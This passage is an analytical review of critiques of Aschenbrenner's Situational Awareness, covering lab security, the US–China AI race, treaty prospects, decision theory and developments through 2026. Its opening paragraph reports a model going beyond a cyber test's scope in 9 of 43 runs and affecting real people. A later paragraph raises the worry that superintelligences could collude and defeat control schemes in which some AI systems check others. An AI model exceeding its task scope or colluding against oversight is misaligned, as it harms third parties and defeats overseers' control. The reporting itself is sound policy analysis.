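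Current models do not always obey even basic side constraints, such as staying within the scope of a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. People could still understand what the model had done, but Aschenbrenner does not expect that to be true of superintelligence.

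### Have developers given up time for safety?

Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that no lab had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. That is less true now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he heads, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and the commenter Roger Dearnaley replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

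Amodei called a six-week gap in pretraining very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, Anthropic gave up 12% to 23% of the usual lead over China. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. A six-week gap in pretraining also need not set a company back by six weeks, because the company can carry on with other research in the meantime.

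The delay is good evidence that a leading company will make some sacrifice for safety before anything has gone wrong. It is much weaker evidence of what a company would do at the critical point in Aschenbrenner's plan, when it might have to stop for six months with superintelligence close and a rival just behind.

The lead is also shorter than he hoped. He gave two years as an example of a healthy lead, and Amodei's figures put the actual one at a year or less. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years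 of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. If he is right, America could use its whole lead for alignment and still not make the risk that small.

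## Lab security, the race with China and The Project

Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner agree most about security. Mowshowitz is 95% sure that the AI labs can't protect their secrets from a hostile state. He says the labs have admitted that their security is inadequate and aren't trying to stop states. He assigns most of the other 5% to the possibility that their security is good and they have orders not to say so.

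Aschenbrenner expects stolen weights to matter most once models can do AI research. For the moment, he worries more about algorithms, because the labs are inventing the methods for AGI now and an employee could explain the key ones in an hour-long call. He thinks keeping them secret could be worth as much to America as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Mowshowitz sees only a 45% chance that today's secrets will be that important to future systems, and he is even less sure of that number than of his others.

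Aschenbrenner wants data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, with heavily vetted researchers working in secure rooms. He thinks only the government can provide this. A lab that slows its research by 10% for security falls behind its competitors, so no lab wants to go first, although America would keep more of its lead if every lab did the same. Mowshowitz is 85% sure that the government must help with security and 95% sure that it must insist on it. He is also 90% persuaded that the largest data centers belong in America or allied countries, because a dictatorship that hosted one could seize the computers or copy the weights.

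Mowshowitz would want better lab security even if AGI were decades away, so wanting it doesn't commit him to a race with China. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the same distinction after Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had called his worries about Chinese espionage racist. She found the accusation outrageous, but thought it equally outrageous to start an arms race because the other side might otherwise win.

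Weak security is even a reason not to race. Mowshowitz argues in the podcast post that it is pointless for America to develop its software faster if China can copy whatever American labs develop. People who want to stop building more powerful AI also need good security, since a pause achieves little if someone else can take the model and keep developing it.

### The case for a race

The case for racing China needs several further claims, and Mowshowitz is much less sure of most of them.

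| Claim | Mowshowitz's estimate |
|---|---|
| A few months' lead in superintelligence would decide a war | 90% |
| A Chinese victory would lead to a dystopia | 25% |
| China or another country becomes a serious rival, unless America stops for years | 50% |
| Both governments understand the situation in time | At most 70% |
| The US government takes at least as much control as Aschenbrenner predicts | 70% |
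| There is no good deal to make with China | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities would be wrong because most of them are conditional on Aschenbrenner being roughly right about the technology, and the 70% for government control already accounts for the chance that officials notice too late.

Sam Harsimony, another critic, doubts that a lead would be decisive. He expects rivals to catch up quickly, and thinks even a few years would be too short to build the necessary weapons. He calls disabling an enemy's nuclear arsenal in time a pipe dream. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of tiny drones that find missile launchers and submarines, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. Mowshowitz sides with Aschenbrenner. He expects the leader to pull further ahead unless someone steals the weights, and he thinks a true superintelligence would find some way around nuclear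 weapons, though he can't say how.

If they are right, a country that is losing the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival wins. Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first to be tremendous. Mowshowitz thinks uncertainty would usually prevent open war, because nobody would know exactly when a rival was about to succeed, but he is less confident about Taiwan.

Aschenbrenner fears that a victorious China would impose a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, with robot police and near-perfect lie detectors. Mowshowitz would much rather America won, but he thinks China's leaders want what they consider good, and that much of the cruelty of dictatorships comes from a fear of losing power that a superintelligence would remove. He worries more about everyone losing. He also gives only a 70% chance that America would handle alignment more responsibly than China,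 and at most a 30% chance that the difference would be enough to call America responsible.

Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete by stealing algorithms and building faster. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as America has in total. Mowshowitz agrees that a country that can steal everything can't fall far behind, but he thinks America invests more and is better at this kind of work.

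Aschenbrenner expects Washington to react to AI as it did to Covid, when the government ignored the danger for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions. But Mowshowitz argues that the government acted on Covid well after it was too late, and that if it is equally late with AI, it may no longer be in charge.

David Manheim thought the geopolitical part of the essay was the least well supported. Aschenbrenner hedges about technology, Manheim said, but describes only one way governments might respond. In that scenario, officials understand AI's military value quickly enough to take over the labs, yet never learn that they are likely to lose control of what they build. Officials briefed on the first point will probably hear about the second. They may not believe it, or may decide that losing to China is worse, but Aschenbrenner needs to explain why.

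Even if The Project begins, it may not put the government in control. Mowshowitz objects to the comparison with Boeing, which he says has been hollowed out in a way no real arm of the government would have allowed.

### Would a deal hold?

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could mean falling behind forever. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left America and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. A country that secretly built a few more gained very little, whereas a secret superintelligence program that got a few months ahead could gain a decisive advantage.

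Mowshowitz answers that large data centers are hard to hide, so inspectors might be able to monitor them and notice an attempt to break out of a deal. He admits that he has no foolproof plan, but puts at least 50% on a deal being enforceable in theory. He gives a 60% chance that no good deal exists, and an 80% chance of no deal once he includes the possibility that America or China would fail to recognize a good one. His estimates therefore imply that if a good deal does exist, there is a 50% chance that bad judgment will prevent it, and he thinks America is more likely to be at fault.

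Aschenbrenner's plan also ends with a deal, which America would offer once it was clearly winning. Mowshowitz would still try this, but he doubts it is more realistic than negotiating earlier. China would have to accept a humiliating position and trust America to keep its word after America no longer needed to.

### Decision theory and the race

A simple game shows why Mowshowitz thinks causal decision theory makes cooperation look more hopeless than it is. America and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives America's result first.

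| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under causal decision theory, America takes China's choice as given. Racing gets America 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. So America races, China reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back.

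*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, considers a player who faces a perfect psychological twin. Whatever one concludes, the other will conclude too, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. A player who uses functional decision theory therefore holds back. Real rivals aren't twins, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends the reasoning to players whose decisions are merely similar. Suppose that China's choice matches America's with probability *p*. On average, America gets:

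- from holding back: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from racing: 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. When *p* is 80%, holding back has an expected payoff of 2.4, compared with 1.6 for racing. When *p* is 60%, holding back has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 2.2 for racing. The threshold would change if the payoffs assigned to each outcome were different.

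The argument needs both governments' decisions to come from the same way of reasoning, and it is doubtful that they do. Governments often behave alike, but that may be because they face similar pressures or react to each other, in which case one government's private decision to hold back wouldn't mean that the other had made the same decision. A player who uses functional decision theory also stops cooperating with one who doesn't, so if Chinese leaders reason causally, the argument gives America no reason to hold back. The theory is incomplete too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that it would need something like a formal theory of how one decision logically determines another. Mowshowitz says that he has seen the decision theory and "it can be done", but he doesn't show that Washington and Beijing meet its conditions.

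A simpler argument for cooperation also works under causal decision theory. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that even a country racing alone does worse than if both held back. In the game above, this lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to, say, 2. Each side then does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, holding back is better if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back. Monitoring helps by making each side more confident that the other is holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

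Which game the countries are playing depends largely on alignment. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of its superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner does, will value winning alone far more than someone who expects it to lose control. A deal could still fail if the danger of losing control were real but leaders didn't believe it was.

Mowshowitz also worries that superintelligences might work out functional decision theory and cooperate so closely that they act as one agent. This would undermine any plan for people to stay in control by having some AI systems check others.

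### Talking a race into existence

Mowshowitz thought the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including his decision to publish, was that it could cause the race it predicted. Harsimony made the same complaint, and asked readers to imagine how much worse off everyone would be after a "solar arms race". Richard Ngo thought a reckless race was far less inevitable than Situational Awareness suggests, because frightened leaders might realize that they shared the same danger.

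A later critique, "Against Aschenbrenner", developed this objection using a 2023 study by the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears examined how great powers responded to threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone hole, and found that the powers tended to fail when leaders treated the threat as a matter of national survival. By the critique's count, Situational Awareness uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. The critique also challenged the plan to build a lead and then use it for safety, arguing that officials told that national survival depended on staying ahead would find it hard to slow down. They might also believe they were in a close race when they weren't, as Americans did during the "missile gap" of the Cold War.

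Sears's cases fit this explanation, but they don't show that language caused the failures, because great powers that already distrust each other are likely both to talk about national survival and to cooperate badly. Mowshowitz himself says in the podcast post that both parties in Washington already agreed on beating China and applied that goal to AI, so Aschenbrenner didn't introduce the idea. His essay may have added the belief that the winner takes everything, which makes compromise harder.

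*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that, so far, only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. If America draws China into one, America could lose the race or start a war that turns nuclear, or both countries could lose control of the AI. The finding about Washington fits the fear that talk of a race could start one, although China would have good reason to keep quiet about a serious program if it had one.

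### Bensinger's alternative

Rob Bensinger's June 2024 *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* called for an American-led alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people until humanity was in a radically different position. As a first step, governments would restrict advanced AI development to a few computing clusters under the same monitoring rules, with no exceptions for themselves. Companies could still rent the computers. The aim was to make a shutdown possible if enough governments later decided they needed one.

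Bensinger thinks this requires less of governments than The Project does. Governments ban things all the time and often copy each other's laws. For The Project to succeed, a large bureaucracy would have to make several scientific breakthroughs within a few years and recognize which of its answers were right. He compares that to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. He also finds it strange to expect that officials who understand the danger well enough to manage it would gamble their country on building the technology when they could work with allies to block it.

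Critics in the replies thought Bensinger underestimated the difficulties of a pause. One said that convincing every important government of a high risk of doom was wildly improbable, and that a small breakdown in enforcement could be catastrophic as chips and algorithms improved. Another feared that a ban on large clusters would push researchers towards methods that need less computing power and are harder to police, as drug prohibition encouraged more potent drugs. Bensinger accepted that a pause wouldn't be a permanent solution, but hoped that with luck it could gain decades of extra time.

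Aschenbrenner would say that nobody could agree on or enforce Bensinger's plan, and Bensinger would say that Aschenbrenner's plan can't solve alignment in the time available. Mowshowitz takes seriously the idea that both objections may be right. If they are, and nobody finds a third option, he thinks everyone probably dies whichever plan people attempt. He says every proposal he has heard either requires solving an impossible-level problem or involves large sacrifices or compromises.

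### The record by December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected open models, whose developers publish the weights, to lag a couple of years behind the best private ones. Mowshowitz thought it 70% likely that they would fall further behind. The two-year scorecard put the leading Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind in mid-2026. This weakens the argument for a race, because America would have little time to use a lead that lasts only months. But if both men are right that a few months are decisive, even a small gap could matter.

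Better security would also do less to preserve the lead than Aschenbrenner hoped. DeepSeek made technical advances of its own, and Chinese labs have collected millions of conversations with Claude, which they can use to train their models. This technique, called distillation, requires only access to the product, so guarding the weights doesn't prevent it.

Espionage remains a problem. In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips. It is hard to judge from public evidence whether the labs could now keep out a determined state. Anthropic's training delay, partly for security, suggests that it takes the threat seriously and wasn't satisfied with its defenses.

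China has not behaved as though it were in an all-out race. A commenter on one of the 2026 evaluations pointed out that the Chinese government had discouraged or delayed imports of powerful Nvidia chips, apparently to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. American policy has also been inconsistent. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites looser export controls as a departure from the security response Aschenbrenner expected, and finds his forecasts of computing and energy more convincing than his forecasts of politics. Washington has since tightened one rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change, which took effect on November 19 and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such data centers had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them.

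The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement. Mowshowitz had urged America to talk to China, and it is now doing so. But the governments have announced no limits on training and no inspections, so Aschenbrenner's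 claim that a deal would collapse remains untested.

Nothing like The Project exists. The leading labs are still separate, competing companies, and no group of a few hundred researchers has moved to a secure site. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right. He also said an earlier start would be better, because the government would need a couple of years to secure the labs and prepare its officials before takeoff. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, most of that preparation time has already passed.
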